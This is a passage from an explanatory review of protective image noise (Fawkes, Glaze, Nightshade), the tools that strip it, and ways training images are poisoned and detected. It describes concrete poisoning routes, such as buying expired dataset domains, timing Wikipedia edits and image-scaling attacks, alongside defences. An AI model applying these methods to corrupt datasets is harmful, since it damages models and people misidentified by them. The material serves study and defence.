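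The researchers first confirmed that Fawkes and LowKey could work. One older face network had an error rate between 55% and 77% for users of either tool, compared with 8% for everyone else. They then tried two ways of defeating the noise.

The first was to train the network on pictures altered by the tools, which anyone can download or use online. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran the tools on photographs of up to 265 people and trained the network to give each person's original and altered pictures the same name. The network then recognised other users of the tools as well as the average person. This is easier than adversarial training because the noise can't adapt to the new network.

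Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also trained a detector on pictures of 25 people. It recognised altered pictures of 20 other people with 99.8% precision and recall, so almost every picture it flagged was altered and it missed almost none. A trainer could use such a detector to discard the altered pictures and keep any clean ones. The researchers worry that police might also take an interest in people who use the tools.

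The second way was to wait for a better network. The original Fawkes worked only against its surrogate, the network used to compute its noise. Version 1.0, from April 2021, caused a 100% error rate on its own surrogate and worked against several other networks, but failed against MagFace, a newer face network. LowKey worked against MagFace but was much weaker against a version of CLIP, a general image network from OpenAI, that the researchers had adapted to faces. That network misidentified 16% of the protected users' pictures, about twice its 8% error rate on ordinary pictures.

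MagFace came out a month before Fawkes 1.0, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey. These tests therefore show that the noise failed on some models that already existed. They don't show that it stopped working as models improved, which makes them weaker evidence about the effect of waiting for better models.

An experiment on ordinary objects is more convincing. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues computed noise of up to 16 levels to fool four networks available in 2015, then tested it on later ones. A network from the end of 2015 labelled 8% of the altered pictures correctly, compared with 76% of the clean ones. For a vision transformer from 2020, the figures were 57% and 83%. The noise was added to the pictures being classified rather than to the training pictures, but Fawkes and LowKey also depend on noise that carries over from one network to another.

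Updating Fawkes doesn't protect pictures already posted. When half of a user's pictures carried noise from the first version and half from version 1.0, the error rate on the new version's surrogate was 6%, compared with 100% when all of them carried the new noise. Even a single unaltered picture online could greatly reduce the protection. Shan and colleagues had anticipated this problem and reported more than 80% protection with half the pictures unaltered, if the user also created a second, invented identity. But a trainer can restrict the gallery to photographs posted before any of these tools existed.

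Fawkes's developers, Shan and colleagues, don't seem to have published a direct reply, but they concede in their paper that the tool isn't future-proof. When it launched, their colleague Ben Zhao expected "short term countermeasures" but thought such tools would keep a significant role in the long run, according to the University of Chicago's computer science department, where they work.

The objection rules out a lasting guarantee, but the noise may still give some protection against an operator who keeps using a vulnerable network and doesn't train against the noise. The user can't tell which kind of operator has her pictures, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that a false sense of security could lead people to post photographs they would otherwise have kept private. They conclude that people need legislation rather than better noise.

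### Protective tools in 2026

Fawkes had more than 840,000 downloads by May 2022. BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* shows it running on a Windows 11 computer, but that is no evidence that it still protects anyone.

*Unlearnable Faces* (2026) concerns noise that survives the extraction of a face from a photograph. In *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) list 13 privacy tools based on faint pixel noise, the three newest of which are meant to mislead multimodal language models rather than conventional face recognisers. They find that researchers still test most protective methods against opponents who don't adapt, or adapt only weakly, and that there is little evidence from outside controlled benchmarks.

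Removing the noise has also become easier. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) shows that general image-editing models can do it without special training, given instructions such as "Denoise this image". In eight case studies covering six kinds of protection, the models removed noise meant to prevent face manipulation, the copying of an artist's style and other misuse. Larger and newer models did better.

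Pleimling and colleagues also tried to strengthen the owner's protection by accounting for the denoiser when computing the noise, but the denoiser still removed it. They think smoother, coarser changes may last longer, but cropping less than 1% of the picture removed the watermark of this kind that they tested. They didn't test Fawkes or LowKey, and they report the best of eight prompts for each case, which slightly overstates the models' performance. But a person with no technical skill can now attempt a kind of purification that used to require a specialist.

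### Glaze, Nightshade and LightShed

Artists use similar noise against image generators, which learn to produce pictures from captions. The Chicago group that developed Fawkes also made Glaze, which is meant to stop a generator from learning an artist's style, and Nightshade, which is meant to damage the generator. A picture altered by Nightshade still matches its caption to a person, but its features resemble something else to the model, so a picture captioned "dog" might teach the model to associate the word with cats. The two programs together have more than 8.8 million downloads, according to LightShed's developers, whose program removes both kinds of noise.

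Artists can run a new version of Glaze on their next pictures, but they can't update the copies that scrapers already have. After other researchers attacked Glaze by adding noise and enlarging the pictures, or by purifying them with a diffusion model, its developers released version 2.1 and pointed out that both attacks reduce image quality. *GLEAN* (2024) then trained a network to remove version 2.1's noise and reports promising results.

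Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, use the public tools to make their own protected pictures and train a network to recognise the noise. As *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, the network suppresses what a picture shows and amplifies the structure of the perturbation. It then produces a detection score and an estimate $\hat{n}$ of the noise, and subtracts that estimate from the protected picture $y$:

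$$\hat{x}=y-\hat{n}$$

LightShed's best-known figure, 99.98%, is its true positive rate for detecting Nightshade, meaning that it missed about one in 5,000 Nightshade pictures. Its true negative rate was 100%, so it flagged no unaltered pictures. The project's website calls the 99.98% "accuracy" and mentions removal in the same sentence, so readers could easily mistake it for the share of pictures that LightShed restores. Foerster and colleagues say that removal is also effective.

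*Nightshade* (2023) argues that a company able to detect the poisoned pictures would leave them out of its training data, so the noise would act as a "do-not-train" filter. Detection alone could therefore give Nightshade's users what they want. If the company can also remove the noise, users lose this benefit because the company can train on the cleaned pictures.

Foerster and colleagues present their work as help for artists. One of them, Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi, calls it a chance to "co-evolve defenses". The team shares the code only with researchers who ask for it. In a University of Cambridge press release, Foerster says that creators need to know they are still at risk.

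### Self-defence or sabotage

People who defend protective noise argue that owners have few other options. Zhang and colleagues write that an owner controls a picture only until its release, while courts and regulators act after the misuse. They call the owner the "protector" and the company the "adversary". *Nightshade* calls its noise a disincentive, meant to persuade companies to respect owners' decisions to opt out of training. On this view, the noise does not harm a company that takes only pictures it has permission to use.

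The argument for calling protective noise sabotage is based first on its effect on the model. Shan and colleagues class users as the "attackers", though only as a technical term, and Li, Chen and colleagues warn that companies could use unlearnable data against competitors. The noise can also harm people who took no part in the scraping. A recogniser corrupted by Fawkes labels the user's picture with another person's name, which could be serious for that person if the police rely on the match. Shan and colleagues don't measure this risk.

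The damage spreads further with some tools than with others. When Huang, Ma and colleagues altered only the bird pictures in CIFAR-10, a network trained on the data misclassified birds but still recognised the other classes. Protecting one's own face or pictures this way seems much closer to withholding them than to sabotage.

Nightshade is harder to defend on those grounds because it targets words that other people also use. Its developers suggest that Disney might poison its pictures of Cinderella and coordinate with others on "mermaid". Disney has a strong claim to its own Cinderella but none to mermaids in general, and someone who asks a generator for a mermaid may have nothing to do with how the generator's maker got its data. The developers would presumably answer that the maker chose to train on pictures without permission and is responsible for the result.

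No court seems to have ruled on whether people may poison their own pictures. The lawsuits that Zhang and colleagues cite, *Andersen v. Stability AI* and *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, concern companies that allegedly used pictures without permission. Copyright protects particular works rather than a style, which helps explain why artists turned to Glaze.

Two laws may help owners indirectly. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to respect machine-readable copyright reservations. An explicit notice fits that description better than hidden noise, which a company must detect before it can comply. In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act creates liability for removing or altering copyright management information. *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023), a reply to a method of stripping Glaze noise, refers to this liability.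 But the Act applies the term to details such as the title, the author's name and the terms of use, so it may not cover noise that contains none of these.

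## How altered images enter a dataset and how they are detected

People who perturb their own photographs only have to post them and wait for a scraper to collect them. Someone who wants to alter other people's pictures needs another way into the dataset. They can take over the websites that host the pictures, exploit the software that resizes them, or work for a company that handles them.

### Expired domains

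The maintainers of many large image datasets publish only a list of web addresses, each with a label or caption. Everyone who trains on the dataset downloads the pictures from those addresses. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) explains that storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage maintainers from distributing the pictures themselves. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion pictures, which would fill several hundred terabytes.

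The pictures at the listed addresses can change even though the list doesn't. When a domain's holder stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and put different files at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer saw one picture and later downloaders get another. The buyer can't change the captions, but can read them in the published list and buy the domains whose captions suit the attack.

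Carlini and colleagues measured how many pictures were exposed by looking up every domain in the datasets. They did this from two data centres, in May and August 2022, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found no record. Then they checked which expired domains were for sale, left out those held by squatters, and calculated what share of the pictures $1,000 would buy. The last column gives minimum figures.

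| Dataset | Year | Pictures listed | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (faces) | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub (faces) | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% |
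| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% |

(The paper's text gives 0.02% to 0.79% for the same budget, but its table gives 0.01% to 0.61%.) These shares amount to about 600 pictures in FaceScrub and 200,000 in LAION-400M. For $60 a year, a buyer could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures.

Older datasets are generally more exposed, but a new one isn't safe either. On the day COYO-700M came out, $1,000 would have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its images, because some domains had expired during the nearly one year its makers spent collecting image addresses.

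The attack only affects people who download the pictures after the attacker buys the expired domains. To count them, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets, served no pictures, and logged the requests. In six months, they recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

They also tested the effect by training a CLIP-type network on a copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made the network give one chosen picture the wrong label 60% of the time. Replacing the same number made a safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time. The attacker in this test could replace whole pictures, so the result doesn't show how many faintly perturbed ones an attack would need. Gradient matching, which stays within a perturbation budget, required altering about half the pictures in an ImageNet class.

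A related attack requires control of a page for only a few minutes. Datasets built from Wikipedia use its regular snapshots, and Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when the snapshot program would reach an article. An edit made shortly before then stays in the snapshot even if a moderator soon reverts it. They estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English articles this way, ignoring limits on how fast one person can edit. The estimate covers edits in general, and they didn't measure how often the attack would work for images.

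### Pictures that change when a program shrinks them

A photograph can also pass inspection at full size and then become a different picture when it is resized before training. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2021) notes that any practical system has to resize its images. Xiao, Chen and colleagues described how to exploit this step in *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019). In an example from *Decamouflage* (2020), a person sees a sheep in the original image, but the resized version given to the model shows a wolf.

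The attacker starts from the picture $S$ that people should see and the picture $T$ that the model should get, and looks for the smallest change $\Delta$ that turns one into the other after scaling:

$$\min_\Delta\;\|\Delta\|_2^2\quad\text{where}\quad \text{scale}(S+\Delta)\approx T$$

*On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) traces the weakness behind these attacks to scaling programs that give some pixels more weight than others. The simplest program shrinks a picture from 2,240 to 224 pixels a side by keeping one pixel from each 10 × 10 block. An attacker who knows which pixels it keeps can change only those, leaving 99% of the picture untouched. The changes to those pixels can far exceed the usual limit of eight intensity levels, but the pixels are so sparse that a person may not notice them.

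*Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (Quiring and Rieck, 2020) used image-scaling attacks to hide backdoor triggers and the overlays used in clean-label poisoning. The hidden poisons worked as well as undisguised ones, and the detectors of the time did not reliably expose them. Someone checking the original files would no longer see a 30% overlay like the one in the feature collision experiments.

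Unlike most attacks in this field, this one has a fairly complete remedy. The attacker needs to know the output size, and the scaling program must ignore most of the pixels. Area scaling averages all 100 pixels in each block, so to shift the result by 50 levels the attacker would have to shift those pixels by an average of 50 levels, which anyone could see. *Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) claims that its defence prevents every variant of the attack, and reports tests against attackers who knew about the defence.

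Detection has improved too. In the 2023 paper, Quiring, Müller and Rieck report that they can reliably detect attacks that change the whole scaled picture, even if the attacker adapts to the detector. They also report strong results when only a small part changes, as with a small trigger. A simpler precaution is to inspect the pictures after resizing.

### Insiders and suppliers

Carlini and colleagues assume that everyone who maintains or distributes a dataset is honest. A commercial training set may also pass through a labelling contractor, a storage company and a supplier of image-processing software, and any of them could alter it. A compromised denoiser, for example, could add a pattern to every picture of one class.

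An insider who controls the labels as well as the pixels can plant a backdoor with far fewer altered pictures, and one who can edit the finished model doesn't need to alter any. Lukas and Kerschbaum put a backdoor into a small subset of a model's weights and found it harder to detect and remove than backdoors planted by poisoning.

### What a hash can check

A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file into a 256-bit number. Changing even one bit of the file produces a completely different number. A maintainer can publish the hash of each picture next to its address, and a downloader can recompute the hashes and discard every picture that doesn't match. This stops split-view poisoning, no matter how faint the perturbation is.

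A downloader that accepts only exact matches also rejects pictures that a website has merely recompressed or cropped. Carlini and colleagues compared the original 2018 files of CC3M with a new download in 2023. Of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million still matched the originals. Such a downloader would therefore have lost more than 60% of the available pictures, most of them presumably harmless.

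Six datasets have published SHA-256 hashes since Carlini and colleagues contacted their maintainers, and the most popular download program can now check them. But hashes only help if people check them when they download the data. FaceScrub already came with hashes, as did PubFig from version 1.2 onwards, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them.

A perceptual hash is meant to stay the same when a picture is recompressed or resized. One simple kind shrinks the picture to an 8 × 8 greyscale grid and records which cells are brighter than average. In a 224 × 224 pixel picture, each cell averages 784 pixels, so randomly raising or lowering each pixel by eight brightness levels typically changes a cell by only about 0.3 levels. The hash will almost always stay the same or nearly so, which means that a check loose enough to allow harmless recompression will also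 miss the perturbation. Carlini and colleagues add that an attacker can also design a poisoned picture to fool the perceptual hash.

Neither kind of hash helps if someone altered the picture before the maintainer computed the first hash. A photograph that its owner cloaked before posting will match, and so will one that an insider altered before it entered the index. A scaling attack also goes undetected if it was in the original file, because the hash covers the full-size picture and not the scaled-down version the model receives.

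### Signed records

A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed, but not where it came from. A signed provenance record can show both. Under C2PA, an industry standard better known as Content Credentials, a camera or editing program attaches a record containing a hash of the picture and a description of what was done to it, and signs the record with a private key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that nobody has changed the record or the picture since.

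An editing program can add its own signed entry to an image's provenance record, so a legitimate crop appears as a documented step, whereas a plain hash would show only a mismatch. If a denoising supplier later turns out to be dishonest, the developer can find the images its software processed, provided the supplier recorded its work.

The signature identifies who is making a claim about the picture, but it doesn't guarantee that the pixels are free of perturbations. A Fawkes user can sign her cloaked photograph, and a dishonest supplier can truthfully record that it denoised a picture. A missing record proves little, since most pictures never had one and many websites strip such data from uploads. (Zhang and colleagues use the word "provenance" for signals hidden in the pixels themselves, which is a different technique.)

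Carlini and colleagues propose a public log of each dataset's addresses, labels and hashes, similar to the logs that record website certificates. If a dishonest maintainer then gave one customer a different list, someone might notice.

### Labels that are suspiciously easy to predict

If there is no trusted earlier copy to compare against, the developer has to look for evidence in the images. Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023), in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, use the fact that many protective perturbations are linearly separable. They train a linear classifier or a two-layer network on the dataset, measure its accuracy on the same images, and treat accuracy above 70% as a sign of tampering, because such simple models normally do much worse on unaltered photographs.

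In their other test, they raise or lower every pixel value in the training pictures by half of the full brightness range, train a ResNet-18 on the result, and test it on pictures from the same collection with normal brightness. The shift is so large that a network that has learned from the scenes does badly, but one that has learned from the perturbation still does well because the differences between neighbouring pixels are unchanged. The threshold is again 70%.

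| CIFAR-10 with | Linear classifier | Two-layer network | Trained on darkened pictures | Trained on brightened pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alteration | 46.53% | 57.33% | 49.08% | 42.12% |
| Error-minimising noise | 99.99% | 99.77% | 97.85% | 100% |
| Error-maximising noise | 80.48% | 98.52% | 99.96% | 99.20% |
| Autoregressive noise | 46.96% | 96.75% | 90.96% | 99.98% |
| One-pixel shortcut | 99.94% | 99.78% | 98.66% | 85.13% |
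| Contrastive poisoning | 47.49% | 56.87% | 81.31% | 78.28% |
| CUDA | 97.89% | 80.40% | 13.62% | 25.08% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that all the existing methods are easy to detect. Every alteration in the table fails at least one test, but no single test detects them all. Both simple classifiers miss contrastive poisoning, probably because its noise was designed for training without labels. Both brightness tests miss CUDA, perhaps because its cue is partly the picture's overall brightness, which the shift disturbs.

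Zhu and colleagues count errors by dataset, not by individual picture. They tested about 30 altered datasets made from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes. At the 70% threshold, the linear classifier missed six, the two-layer network one, the darkening test one and the brightening test two. None of the tests flagged any of the three unaltered datasets. With only three, though, a test with a true false-alarm rate just above 60% would still flag none of them about one time in twenty.

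False alarms are a concern because some untampered datasets are easy to classify. A linear classifier gets about 92% on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, so this test would wrongly report tampering. Product photos could also trigger it if a shop used a different backdrop for each type of product. The test detects shortcuts but doesn't show whether anyone made them on purpose. A developer would want to know about an accidental shortcut too, but this evidence alone doesn't justify accusing a supplier.

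Mixing in clean images weakens the signal. The darkening test gave the following accuracies for five kinds of noise, compared with 49% for an unaltered dataset.

| Share of pictures altered | Accuracy in the darkening test | Kinds of noise detected |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98–100% | 5 of 5 |
| 80% | 85–87% | 5 of 5 |
| 60% | 73–79% | 5 of 5 |
| 40% | 61–72% | 2 of 5 |
| 20% | 52–71% | 1 of 5 |

The missed cases matter less for an availability attack than for a backdoor. Noise on 40% of the pictures hardly damages the model, but a backdoor may need only 1% of the training set and would probably go unnoticed. Developers could detect more attacks by running the test separately on the pictures from each website or supplier. If one supplier has altered everything it delivered, the altered share of that batch is 100%, however small the batch is compared with the whole dataset.

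The developer also has to run the test on undistorted pictures. With the strong cropping and recolouring used in contrastive learning, the two-layer network scored 27.41% on clean CIFAR-10 and 27.27% on pictures with robust error-minimising noise, so the scores no longer separated the two. Even ordinary crops and flips can make the linear version fail. Zhu and colleagues didn't test noise designed to evade their detectors. Autoregressive noise evades the linear classifier without being designed to, which suggests that a deliberate attempt might succeed.

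When every picture in a collection has been altered, an easier check is to test the trained network on a few hundred pictures that the developer has taken herself. Zhu and colleagues trained networks on five fully altered versions of CIFAR-10. The networks correctly labelled at least 99.98% of held-out pictures with the same noise, but only 10 to 15% of clean ones. A developer who tests only on pictures set aside from the collection would see the high accuracy and have no reason to suspect the data.

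### The residue left by a denoiser

Another way to look for perturbations is to denoise each picture and subtract the result from the original. The residue contains the noise and any real detail the denoiser removed. A single residue is hard to interpret, but averaging the residues of a whole class cancels random grain and keeps what they have in common.

Its chances depend on how similar the perturbations are within a class. Zhu and colleagues measured this as an average cosine $s$ between pairs, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The average of $N$ perturbations of equal length keeps about this share of that length:

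$$\sqrt{s+\frac{1-s}{N}}$$

With 5,000 pictures per class, as in CIFAR-10, NTGA's noise ($s = 0.776$) keeps 88% of its length after averaging and should be obvious. Error-minimising noise with a separate pattern for each picture ($s = 0.123$) keeps 35%, error-maximising noise ($s = 0.025$) keeps 16%, and autoregressive noise ($s = 0.0012$) keeps only about 4%. Unrelated random noise keeps 1.4%. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the denoiser moves the whole perturbation into the residue. It also ignores real features that recur in a class, such as the outline of a centred face, which survive averaging too.

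Detectors trained on the output of a particular tool, such as LightShed and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues' detector for altered faces, are far more sensitive and miss almost none of the images altered by that tool. But their low error rates apply only to tools whose output the developer can collect, so she can't infer from them how often the same detector would miss images altered by a new or private method.

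### Training with and without a source

A developer who suspects one supplier can train one model with that supplier's pictures and another without them, then compare the two on trusted test pictures. This method, known as "reject on negative impact", seems like the most direct test because it measures the harm itself.

Checking whether added pictures lower a model's accuracy would probably fail to detect most of the attacks described here. When Huang, Styborski and colleagues mixed clean pictures with ones containing error-minimising noise, the noisy pictures raised accuracy if clean ones were scarce, so a developer using this test would have kept them. Chen and colleagues' backdoor hardly changed accuracy on ordinary faces. A targeted attack changes the model's answer for a single picture that the developer has no reason to include in her test.

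The measurement is also imprecise. With 500 trusted pictures and an accuracy of 94%, chance alone moves the result by about one percentage point, and two training runs on the same data can give different results. Each source tested this way takes one extra training run. The comparison is more promising if one supplier provides and alters an entire class, because the model would then fail on clean pictures of that class.

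For backdoors, comparing the suspect model with a repaired copy works better, but it may not show the developer what triggers the backdoor. Lukas and Kerschbaum found that detectors often recognise a backdoor in a large model without recovering the exact trigger. In small models, an older detector, Neural Cleanse, often missed the backdoor but reconstructed the trigger well when it found one. Lukas and Kerschbaum also point out that stronger attacks have broken earlier methods of filtering poisoned pictures out of a dataset.

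### What official texts ask for

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks and countermeasures is voluntary guidance. It recommends that dataset providers publish cryptographic hashes, and that downloaders check them, to protect against poisoning through hijacked domains.

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance on AI data security. It discusses split-view poisoning and advises curators to attach a hash to every item and periodically download the data again to check for changes. It also recommends digital signatures, records of where data came from, and checks for anomalies before training. The guidance isn't binding and sets no error rate that detectors must meet.

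Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data (data poisoning). The article doesn't specify which tests a provider must run. Some face recognition systems count as high-risk, but an app that identifies garden plants normally wouldn't.

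The duty doesn't apply yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

### Confirmed cases

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of someone poisoning the training images of a deployed recognition system. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset.

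The researchers also looked for signs that anyone had used expired domains for poisoning, by searching for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. In CC3M, they found one such domain, now owned by a squatter who answered every request with an advertisement. In LAION-400M, about 180 million pictures had changed by 2022, but none of the few thousand domains they examined looked malicious.

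That search was better suited to finding replaced pictures than faint noise. Carlini and colleagues no longer had the original files for LAION-400M, so they compared CLIP features and counted a picture as changed if the cosine similarity fell below 0.99. A small perturbation might not have lowered the similarity that far. The search also ended in August 2022 and covered only two datasets.

Protective noise is certainly in circulation, since people have downloaded Fawkes, Glaze and Nightshade millions of times. It is unknown whether it has ever harmed a deployed recogniser. The lack of confirmed attacks is only weak evidence that they don't happen, because a backdoored model passes ordinary accuracy tests and a company that discovered one would have little reason to announce it.
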